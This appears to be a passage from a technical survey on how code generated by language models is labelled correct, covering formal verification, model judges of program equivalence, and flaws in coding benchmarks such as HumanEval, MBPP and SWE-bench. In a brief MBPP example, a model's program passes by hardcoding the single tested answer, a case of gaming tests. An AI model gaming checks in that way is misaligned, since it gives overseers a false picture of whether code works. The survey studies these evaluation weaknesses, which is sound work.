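A proof can cover lists of every length. For `last_max`, the main step is to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that `best` is the position of a largest element among those read so far. This holds after the first element. When a later element is at least as large as the one at `best`, `best` changes to its position. Otherwise `best` stays the same, so the invariant holds in both cases. When the loop ends, the program has read the whole list, so `best` is the position of a largest element in the list, which is exactly what the user asked for. `from_zero` has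 no such proof, because its answer is already wrong after it reads −5 and −2.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as an implementation, a specification and a proof. In Verus and the similar system Dafny, the author adds hints such as loop invariants, and a solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the author writes the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it. A comparison in *P³* (2026) shows that benchmarks differ in which of the three parts the model must write. The last row of this table comes from Serbanuta and colleagues.

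| Benchmark | System | What the model writes | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Lean | Specification, code and proof | Curated by hand |
| CLEVER | Lean | Specification, code and proof | HumanEval |
| Vericoding | Several | Code and proof | 12,504 specifications, from HumanEval, APPS and elsewhere |
| DafnyBench | Dafny | Proof | GitHub and earlier benchmarks |
| VeriContest | Verus | Each part separately, or all three | 1,007 contest problems |

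VeriContest, published in May 2026, tests models on writing code, specifications and proofs, both separately and together. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from 92.18% of the descriptions and correct specifications from 48.31%. Given both the code and the specification, it wrote an accepted proof for 13.95% of the problems. It completed all three tasks for 5.29%.

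The figure for proofs is out of date. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported Lean proofs for all 1,007 problems, stated as 1,325 theorems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. It could submit each proof up to 40 times, revising it after every rejection, but none needed more than seven submissions. The model could fill in the proof but not change the theorem, and it could not use `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept an unproved claim.

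Feedback explains part of the improvement. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public for months, so the model may have seen some in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

#### Errors in the specification

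VeriContest's proofs used specifications that experts had reviewed. Most generated code has no formal specification, and a proof that code meets a bad one can be worthless. If a specification for the largest-element task required the list to have at least one element and also fewer than one, no input would qualify, so every program would satisfy it and the verifier would accept `from_zero`. Dafny also lets programmers declare a statement true without proof or switch off verification for part of a program, so a labeller has to check for both. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) concerns such failures in code that models write and verify, and *DafnyCert* (2026) addresses how to certify that a Dafny specification is strong enough.

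VeriContest tests its specifications on two suites of input-output pairs. A specification must accept the correct pairs in one suite and reject the mutated pairs in the other. For `[3, 8, 5]`, a specification of the largest-element task should accept position 1 and reject positions 0 and 2. A specification that only required a valid position would accept all three, so the mutated pairs would show that it is too weak.

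Serbanuta and colleagues rewrote the specifications for their own tool and checked them with the same suites, which could validate 658 of the 1,007. For most of the rest they relied on review, checking only a sample in some groups, and found none among those they reviewed that was wrong or weaker than the original. A proof covers every input to the program, but confidence in the specification still comes from a finite set of examples and from people or models reading it.

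### Language models as judges

A language model can compare two programs without running them, which is attractive when code is hard to execute. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Compilers and other tools generated some of the pairs, and the rest came from contest submissions. In one pair, the first program counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, and the second does it with a single processor instruction.

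OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 78.0% of its answers correct. Its weakest category was code for graphics chips, where it recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, probably because optimisation had made the two programs in each pair look so different. It also missed a small harmful change to a pair it had correctly judged equivalent. The researchers deleted a line that keeps parallel threads in step, and o3-mini still answered "equivalent". The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier.

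Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, asked whether judges can compare programs that people wrote independently, including in different languages. For each of 500 contest problems they took two accepted solutions and one rejected solution in each of C++, Java and Python. Two accepted solutions counted as equivalent, and an accepted one paired with a rejected one did not. This gave 15 kinds of pair and 7,500 pairs in all, which they put to o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and to eight open models. Here are the results for five of the nine on pairs in different languages:

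| Model | Correct on equivalent pairs | Correct on non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81–85% | 87–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62–64% | 86–92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53–62% | 55–63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99–100% | 2–3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 1–2% |

Mistral-7B answered "equivalent" almost every time. On a benchmark with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, it would score about 50%, so accuracy alone would not reveal this pattern.

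Even o4-mini's error rates are high for a labeller. If one candidate in five were equivalent to the reference and these rates stayed the same, nearly a third of the programs it accepted would be wrong. On same-language pairs, it recognised 83.0% of the equivalent pairs from the easiest problems but 54.2% from the hardest, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. When Sun and colleagues ran it three times on each of 900 pairs, its answer changed between runs on 162 pairs (18%).

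They then examined 81 pairs that o4-mini had got wrong in at least two of the three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, both newer, also failed on 24 of these. Asking o4-mini to reason step by step fixed nine. Of the remaining 72, the researchers concluded that the judge was right and the label wrong in 17, so a judge that is too unreliable to assign labels can still help to find wrong ones. In 13 of the 17, the problem allowed several answers, so two correct programs could differ, as `first_max` and `last_max` do. In the other four, the judge had found a difference that the tests had missed.

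Judges seem to do better at grouping several answers that one model gave to the same task. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash do this and then ran the programs. Of the Python groups with more than one member, 96.1% contained only programs with identical outputs on the tests. However, the judge misplaced 10% to 18% of the programs whose outputs matched, separating them from programs they belonged with. A labeller with this pattern of errors would produce more false fails than false passes.

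Plausible mistakes are a particular problem when a model scores a single completion without a reference. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score code completions from 0 to 10 for relevance and helpfulness, and compared 450 of the scores with the average of three human reviewers. The two differed by more than 2 points in 50 cases. Gemini's score was too high in 31 of them, including 19 where the code looked right but had a subtle error, such as a loop that stopped one step early or the wrong variable. Its score was too low in the remaining 19 cases, six of which involved correct code in an unusual style.

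The judge's prompt did not ask about correctness, so its scores were not meant as correctness labels. Using them that way would rank Mistral Medium 3.5 above GPT-5.5, even though it passed the hidden tests less often. Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest average score, 9.22, and passed on 32.1% of attempts, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.11 and passed on 43.5%.

### Choosing a tool

Every tool suits pure functions, whose results depend only on their arguments and which change nothing else. Differential testing is best run first because it quickly rejects most wrong programs, followed by a symbolic check on the programs that pass. The label "equivalent" is justified only if the symbolic check finished, and it should include the input sizes that the check covered. If the request allows several answers, a checker that accepts any valid one should replace the comparison. A full proof is worthwhile when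 accepting a wrong program would do serious harm and somebody can review the specification.

Numeric code needs a tolerance, because computers round decimal numbers. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6, so exact comparison would reject a harmless regrouping. Differential testing should take its tolerance from the task and include very large, very small and nearly equal numbers. It should also compare each candidate directly with the reference, because matches within a tolerance are not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 does not match 1.016. Proof tools may not support floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of storing decimals. Serbanuta and colleagues had no model of it and had to replace a square root with a whole-number version.

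For stateful code, which changes data that outlives the call, a test should compare the resulting state as well as the return value. GPT-3.5's wrong line for `clear` and the correct one both return nothing and differ only in the jobs they leave behind. The test can generate sequences of calls, run them on both versions from the same starting state, and compare the state and any errors after each call. Symbolic tools can handle short sequences if they track changes to objects, as Cho and colleagues' query does.

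No equivalence checker or verifier covers the whole of a typical repository. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) sets proof tasks inside large projects, but they are already written in Lean. For ordinary software, a practical approach is to run the project's own tests, add new ones for the requested behaviour, and use differential and symbolic checks only for changed functions that can run in isolation. A model judge can help decide which changes a person should read first, especially where its verdict differs from the test results, but that verdict should not be used as the correctness label.

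## Benchmarks of short functions and contest problems

Researchers who need correctness labels rarely build these checks from scratch. Public benchmarks supply tasks, tests and usually reference solutions, so researchers can label a program just by running the tests. The main benchmarks of short functions and contest problems differ in how many wrong programs pass their tests and in how likely current models are to have trained on their solutions.

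### What the tasks ask for

Each HumanEval task gives the first line of a Python function and a comment describing what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. In one task, the function must return the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand because GitHub, the source of Codex's training code, already held solutions to many published problems.

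MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, has 974 Python tasks. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues had crowd workers write a description of each task, usually one sentence, along with a reference solution and three tests. The prompt includes the same three tests that are used to label a program correct or incorrect, so a model can pass by copying the answers. One task was to check whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). The only Woodall number in the tests was 383, and the model's program returned "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else. Austin and colleagues found that such cases were rare.

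APPS contains 10,000 problems from sites such as Codewars and Codeforces, ranging from introductory exercises to competition problems. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) reports an average of 21.2 tests per problem. Most problems require a complete program that reads input and prints output. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) defines two scores: strict accuracy, which is the share of programs that pass every test, and the average share of tests passed. Only strict accuracy labels each program as correct or incorrect. A program that passes 20 of 21 tests contributes 0.95 to the average, but this is not a 95% chance that the program is correct, since it has already failed a test.

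CodeContests also consists of contest problems, which set limits on running time and memory. Li, Choi and colleagues collected it for *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) to train and evaluate AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest-solving system. Its 165 test problems all appeared after the training data, so AlphaCode could not have trained on their solutions, but later models may have. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) continually adds new contest problems so that researchers can test a model on those published after its training data ends.

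People and language models together wrote BigCodeBench's tasks, which involve 723 different function calls from 139 Python libraries.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tests per task | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 8 to 10 | Largely solved |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 764 | Probably contaminated, near its ceiling for the strongest models |
| MBPP | 974 | 3 | Largely solved |
| APPS | 10,000 | 21 | Old public problems, contamination likely |
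| CodeContests | 165 in the test set | 204 | Old public problems, contamination likely |
| LiveCodeBench | 511 in one version, with regular additions | Varies | In use, most informative on recent problems |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Varies | In use |

### Saturation and contamination

In 2021 Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per task. In 2026 Kadam described HumanEval and MBPP as saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes. Saturated benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring calibration because they yield so few failures. If a model solves 160 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, any estimate of how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on just four incorrect programs.

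Too few successes cause the same difficulty. Rathnasuriya and Yang left BigCodeBench out of their AUC comparison because the four open models they tested solved only 6.5% to 23.8% of it, leaving several with few passing programs. A benchmark suits a calibration study when the model being measured solves many of its tasks and fails many, so the choice of benchmark has to change as models improve.

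A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appeared in a model's training data. A model that reproduces a memorized solution may give it high token probabilities and be right, so its confidence can look better calibrated on old tasks than it would on new ones. All the problems in APPS and CodeContests have been online since at least early 2022. They are probably also easy for leading models, given that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of VeriContest's problems.

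Kadam's experiments show that the measured effect of a technique can depend on the age of the tasks. He tested ten techniques for improving the quality of generated code. On the two models with the highest initial pass rates, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ pass rate, one of them by up to 9.94 points. On LiveCodeBench Pro problems from contests held after every model's training data ended, no technique changed the pass rate by more than the statistical uncertainty. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+.

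### Pass@k

Most results on these benchmarks are pass@k scores. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes the test suite. Suppose that each program a model generates for a task passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Nobody knows $p$, so a researcher generates $n$ programs, with $n \ge k$, and counts the number $c$ that pass. Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ seems natural, but for $k$ above 1 the result is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead consider every possible group of $k$ programs from the $n$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one pass is therefore

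$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated experiments equals the true value. All the programs in a given group of $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the expected share of groups in which every program fails is also $(1-p)^k$. This holds even though the groups overlap, because the expected value of an average does not depend on whether its terms are independent. The estimator's expected value is therefore $1-(1-p)^k$. The benchmark's score is the average of the estimates over all tasks.

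With 10 programs, of which 3 pass, and $k = 5$,

$$1 - \frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1 - \frac{21}{252} = 0.917.$$

Substituting $3/10$ for $p$ would give $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.832$, the figure for drawing five programs with replacement, where the same failing program can come up twice. For large $n$ the binomial coefficients become enormous, so software computes the fraction as a product, $\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}(1-k/i)$. In the example this is $\frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{5}{10} = \frac{1}{12}$, which equals $21/252$.

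The pass@5 formula uses only the counts $n$ and $c$, so a result of 0.917 doesn't show which program is right, and it would be the same whatever confidence scores the programs had. Someone who receives five of the ten programs has a 91.7% chance of getting at least one that passes, but a program picked at random from those five has only a 30% chance of passing. As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k is the success rate of a user with an oracle that already knows the tests.

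"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. With 100 programs per task, an oracle that picked a passing program whenever one existed would succeed on 77.5% of tasks. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token succeeded on 44.5%, and generating a single program succeeded on 37.7%. Choosing by log-probability therefore recovered only about a sixth of the gap between one attempt and the oracle. The useful figure for calibration is pass@1, the single-program success rate, which equals the base rate when every task contributes the same number of programs.

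### Stronger tests for HumanEval

For any value of $k$, "passes" means that a program passes the tests, and HumanEval's tests were weak. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus to strengthen them. They gave ChatGPT each task's reference solution and some existing inputs and asked it for difficult new inputs, which produced about 30 per task.

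EvalPlus then generated many more inputs by making small changes suited to the type of data, such as adding 1 to an integer, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a string. For 83 of the tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions that every input must meet, such as $n > 0$, and EvalPlus discarded inputs that broke them. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs, as in ordinary differential testing. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6.

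One task is to return the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python type that does not keep items in order. It passed all the original tests because the items happened to come out in the right order, but it failed a new test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`.

GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, which adds tests to the same problems. Of its 164 programs, 145 passed the original tests and 125 passed the new ones, so a net 20 labels, or 14% of the original passes, changed from correct to incorrect. Across the 26 models tested, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% of its original value, and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. The new tests also changed rankings. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, had tied with ChatGPT at 73.2% on HumanEval but beat it by 64.6% to 63.4% on HumanEval+.

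MBPP has a similar weakness. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 of its problems. Their model had produced at least one program that passed the original tests for 33 of these, but only 29 had a program that passed the harder tests, so about 12% of the problems that seemed solved were not. One of these was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every program that passed the original tests deleted all occurrences, and the three tests missed the error because none used a string with more than two.

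### False passes in contest datasets

Contest sites test submissions thoroughly, but public datasets do not always include those tests. Codeforces, for example, shows only part of any test longer than about 400 characters. To find out how much this matters, Li and colleagues took from each dataset 50 problems that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved, and checked one passing program per problem by hand.

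| Dataset | Tests per problem | Incorrect | Incorrect or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The final version includes tests that Li and colleagues made by altering existing inputs, for instance by changing numbers or swapping characters. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. This guards against wrong expected outputs but removes inputs that have several valid answers. In the largest-element task, if the 30 solutions included both `first_max` and `last_max`, they would have discarded `[4, 9, 9]`. Li and colleagues also dropped evaluation problems whose tests were too few or all had the same expected output, since a program could pass those by always printing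 "YES".

The fall from 62% to 4% is large despite the small sample. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. In the final version, another 42% of the passing programs gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest's limits (last column). If the specification includes those limits, nearly half of the passing labels in that sample are wrong.

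These percentages do not apply to other models, because the share of passes that are false depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that 2% of incorrect programs and all correct programs pass the tests. If a weak model writes 10,000 programs and 100 are correct, 198 incorrect ones also pass, so 66% of the passes are false. If a strong model gets 6,000 of 10,000 right, only 80 incorrect programs pass, and 1.3% of the passes are false. AlphaCode's small version was a weak model with as many as a million attempts per problem, so false passes were likely.

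The more recent solver-based search of Cho and colleagues is another source of tests for contest problems, if someone can determine the correct answer for each new input.

### Errors in reference solutions and expected outputs

More tests do not help if the expected outputs are wrong. Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11% of the tasks. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the ten checks whether a date is valid, and includes the condition

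`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

for rejecting a date. Python applies `and` before `or`, so this rejects the 31st of every month, including December 31. None of the original tests included such a date, so the mistake did no harm until someone generated new tests. Had EvalPlus taken its expected outputs from the old reference, every correct program would have failed.

Spiess and colleagues excluded roughly 75 MBPP problems from their calibration experiments because the reference solutions had errors. Austin and colleagues had confirmed that every MBPP reference solution passes its three tests, but the same person wrote the solution and the tests for each problem and could have made the same mistake in both.

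Austin and colleagues also produced a cleaned set of 426 MBPP problems. In a sample of 100, they changed the wording of 56% of the questions and edited 30% of the test cases. Some tests had compared decimal numbers exactly, and others had required a particular order where order did not matter. After these edits, the share of problems their largest model solved rose from 63% to 79%. Part of this rise comes from clearer wording rather than from tests no longer rejecting correct programs.

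### Measuring the strength of a test suite

A large test suite can still be weak, so researchers need measures of quality other than the number of tests. The simplest is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. A branch is one of the directions the program can take at a decision such as an `if`. Tests with full coverage can still miss a bug. For example, the single test `[3, 8, 5]` executes every line of `from_zero` and both outcomes of its comparison but does not expose its bug.

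Mutation testing measures whether tests detect mistakes. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, and each changed version is called a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. For example, mutation testing can be applied to `last_max` with the three tests `[3, 8, 5]`, `[7, 2, 4]` and `[1, 2, 6]`. Changing `>=` to `<=` gives a mutant that fails the first test, and stopping the loop one element early gives one that fails the third. Changing `>=` to `>` gives a mutant that returns the first largest element instead of the last. It passes all three tests, as it should, because it still does what the user asked. The tests therefore kill both incorrect mutants, but `from_zero` still passes all three tests because none of these changes resembles its error.

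Liu and colleagues compared such measures directly by shrinking HumanEval+. From the full set of tests, they selected small suites that preserved either the branch coverage, the mutants killed, or the wrong programs caught, using programs from models other than the one they were scoring. For GPT-4, the results were:

| Suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
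| Selected by coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Selected by mutants killed | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Selected by wrong programs caught | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

A reduced test set chosen to preserve coverage reproduced only a fifth of the drop in GPT-4's pass rate. Choosing tests to preserve mutant kills reproduced almost half of the drop with about the same number of tests, and choosing them to catch real mistakes by other models reproduced four fifths. A researcher who can run only a limited number of tests would do well to choose them using actual wrong programs.

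Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, checked whether coverage or mutation scores predict the detection of real bugs. Two earlier studies, mostly of human-written tests, had found that these correlations largely vanish among suites of equal size. Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, working from either the buggy or the repaired version of each method. When the models saw correct code, both scores were informative for comparing models, even with suite size held constant. Coverage was unreliable when the models saw buggy code. Mutation scores do not apply in that case, because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original code, which excludes any test that reveals the bug.

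A labeller is in the second situation when a model writes the tests after reading the program being judged. High coverage is then no evidence that the label is right. Tests written from a trusted reference solution are a better basis for the label, and both scores are informative for them.

#### Discriminative power

Coverage and mutation scores usually describe a whole suite. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, define a measure for a single test $j$, its discriminative power:

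$$\delta_j = \alpha_j - \beta_j.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the probability that a correct program passes the test, and $\beta_j$ is the probability that an incorrect one does. Suppose the only programs are `first_max` and `last_max`, which are correct, and `from_zero`, which is incorrect. The test `[3, 8, 5]` has $\delta = 1 - 1 = 0$ because all three pass it. The test `[-5, -2, -9]` has $\delta = 1 - 0 = 1$ because only `from_zero` fails it. A test that accepts only position 1 for `[4, 9, 9]` has $\delta = 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ because `last_max` fails it and `from_zero` passes, so passing this test is evidence that a program is incorrect.

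Computing $\delta_j$ directly requires knowing which programs are correct, which is what the tests are supposed to establish. ACES gets around this by comparing tests with each other. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by their results on the remaining tests, and computes the AUC of that ranking, treating a pass on the test set aside as the correct answer. If $\pi$ is the share of programs that are correct, $p_j$ the share that pass test $j$, and $A_{-j}$ the AUC with which the remaining tests rank truly correct programs above incorrect ones, then

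$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AUC}_j] - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p_j(1-p_j)}\left(A_{-j} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\delta_j.$$

If the remaining tests rank programs better than chance, a test's expected AUC is above one half only when that test has positive discriminative power. ACES gives more weight to such tests and little or none to the others.

In the experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 200 programs and 500 tests for each task. Choosing the program that passed the most tests succeeded on about 69.5% of HumanEval+ tasks, and the better of two ACES variants raised this to 74.4%. The proof assumes that results on different tests are independent among correct programs and among incorrect ones. Real bugs break this assumption, because one mistake can make a program fail many similar tests. If most of the programs and most of the generated tests are based on the same misreading of the task, wrong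 programs can score higher than correct ones. ACES also produces a ranking rather than a yes-or-no label, so it is more useful for deciding which tests to inspect or drop than for labelling programs on its own.

### Test suites written by agents

Newer models write much better code than GPT-3.5, but the tests they write have not improved as much. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. It measured the suites on mutants, which are versions of an application altered to violate one requirement, with an average of 74 per application. The mutants are designed to be hard to catch, and 73% fail exactly one test in the reference suite. In a separate run, the agents built the applications from the same specifications.

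| Model | Mutants killed | Generated tests that are valid | Reference tests its own implementation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

On average, the agents' implementations passed 82% of the reference tests, but no agent's tests killed more than 55.5% of the mutants. Misunderstanding the specification cannot explain much of the gap, because the reference implementation passed most of the agents' tests. Giving the agents a working copy of the application did not raise their scores. Their tests often omitted the combinations of inputs that would expose a violation. For example, one specification required a command to accept several files, and a mutant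 ignored the second file. Opus 5 killed the mutant by testing the command with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one. Sol's test suites were also about 80% smaller than the reference suites.

Labels from suites like these would contain both kinds of error. Even the best agent's tests would accept 44.5% of the mutants, although every mutant violates the specification. The mutation scores are also higher than they would be in real use, because Egashira and colleagues discarded every test that the reference implementation failed, which nobody could do automatically without a reference. If 4% of a 600-test suite is invalid, a correct program fails about 24 tests, and a rule that requires every test to pass labels it incorrect.

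## Benchmarks of changes to real repositories

Much of professional programming consists of changing existing software, and since 2023 the leading benchmarks for coding agents have taken their tasks from real projects. These benchmarks still label each program as correct or incorrect by running tests. Developers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other correct fixes and accept wrong ones.

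### How SWE-bench builds a task

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or feature request on GitHub. Developers resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the project's repository (its code and the record of past changes). The changes to the program become the reference solution, and the changes to the tests become hidden tests. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch.

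The issue in the task django-11099 is that Django, a framework for building websites, accepts usernames that end in a line break. Django's pattern for valid usernames ends in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The reference solution replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string.

A patch is labeled correct only if it passes every test in two groups, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution. For the Django task, such a test would check that a username with a trailing line break is invalid. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the reference fix, and catch patches that break something else, such as the handling of ordinary usernames.

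Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, which makes the second group smaller than it could be. A patch can therefore break a feature whose tests are in a file that SWE-bench never runs.

### Verified, Pro and DeepSWE

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI kept 500. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the remaining tasks as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar repositories.

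SWE-Bench Pro has larger tasks, and its solutions often span several files. To make the hidden tests fairer, it adds to each issue a list of requirements and the names of any new functions that the tests will call. DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve released in May 2026, uses new tasks rather than old pull requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, notes that nobody has merged the solutions into the projects. Datacurve also designed new tests to check observable behaviour rather than a particular implementation.

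| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Source of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 | Python | Original pull requests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | From the same 12 | Python | Original pull requests, after human screening |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 11 | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript | Original commits, after human review |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, Rust | Written for the benchmark |

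### Tests that reject correct patches

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores. It had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers had reviewed each one. The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests enforced details of one implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked features that the description did not mention in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

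The auditors examined only 138 tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for Verified as a whole. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The true share may be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The audit also could reveal little about tests that are too weak, because models tend to pass tasks with weak tests.

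The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too strict. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, can also draw diagrams of a program's classes, and the issue to be resolved is that these diagrams don't show the types that programmers have declared. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that draws the right diagrams with a differently named function fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

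In sympy-18199, the description covers only part of what the tests check. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds every $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. According to the issue, the function misses the root 0 when $a$ is divisible by $p$. The pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two issues. An agent that was 95% confident in such a patch would look overconfident because the patch was wrongly labeled incorrect.

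Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched all of Verified and the public part of Pro for tests of this kind. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the text and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged the tasks for which both models answered no, which were 23% of those in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. One flagged Django task requires only that a date field not crash when someone submits an enormous year, but its test passes only if the output is `"0-0-0"`.

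On 206 tasks with known answers, the two judges together caught 89% of the tasks with unfair tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. All three of OpenAI's original reviewers had agreed on most of these tasks, so the judges are probably less accurate on borderline ones.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Opus 5.5 loosen the unfair tests on Verified and regraded 2,186 patches from leading agents that had failed the original versions. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these patches will be wrong, since looser tests accept more patches of every kind, including incorrect ones. When the researchers forced Opus 5.5 to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The experiment is still good evidence that many failures on Verified are false fails. If all the patches that passed the looser tests were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between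 33 and 60 tasks.

### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up Verified, it recommended Pro instead. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common problem it found was that the tests barely checked the requested change. One task in the forum software NodeBB is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another task, from the project flipt, a test expects the operator "is not one of" to return "false" for the value 3 and the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]`, although 3 is not in the list. The original developers had made that mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark kept the earlier version.

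OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

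The best reported score on Pro had by then reached 80.3%, or about 587 solved tasks, which seems too high for a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of them.

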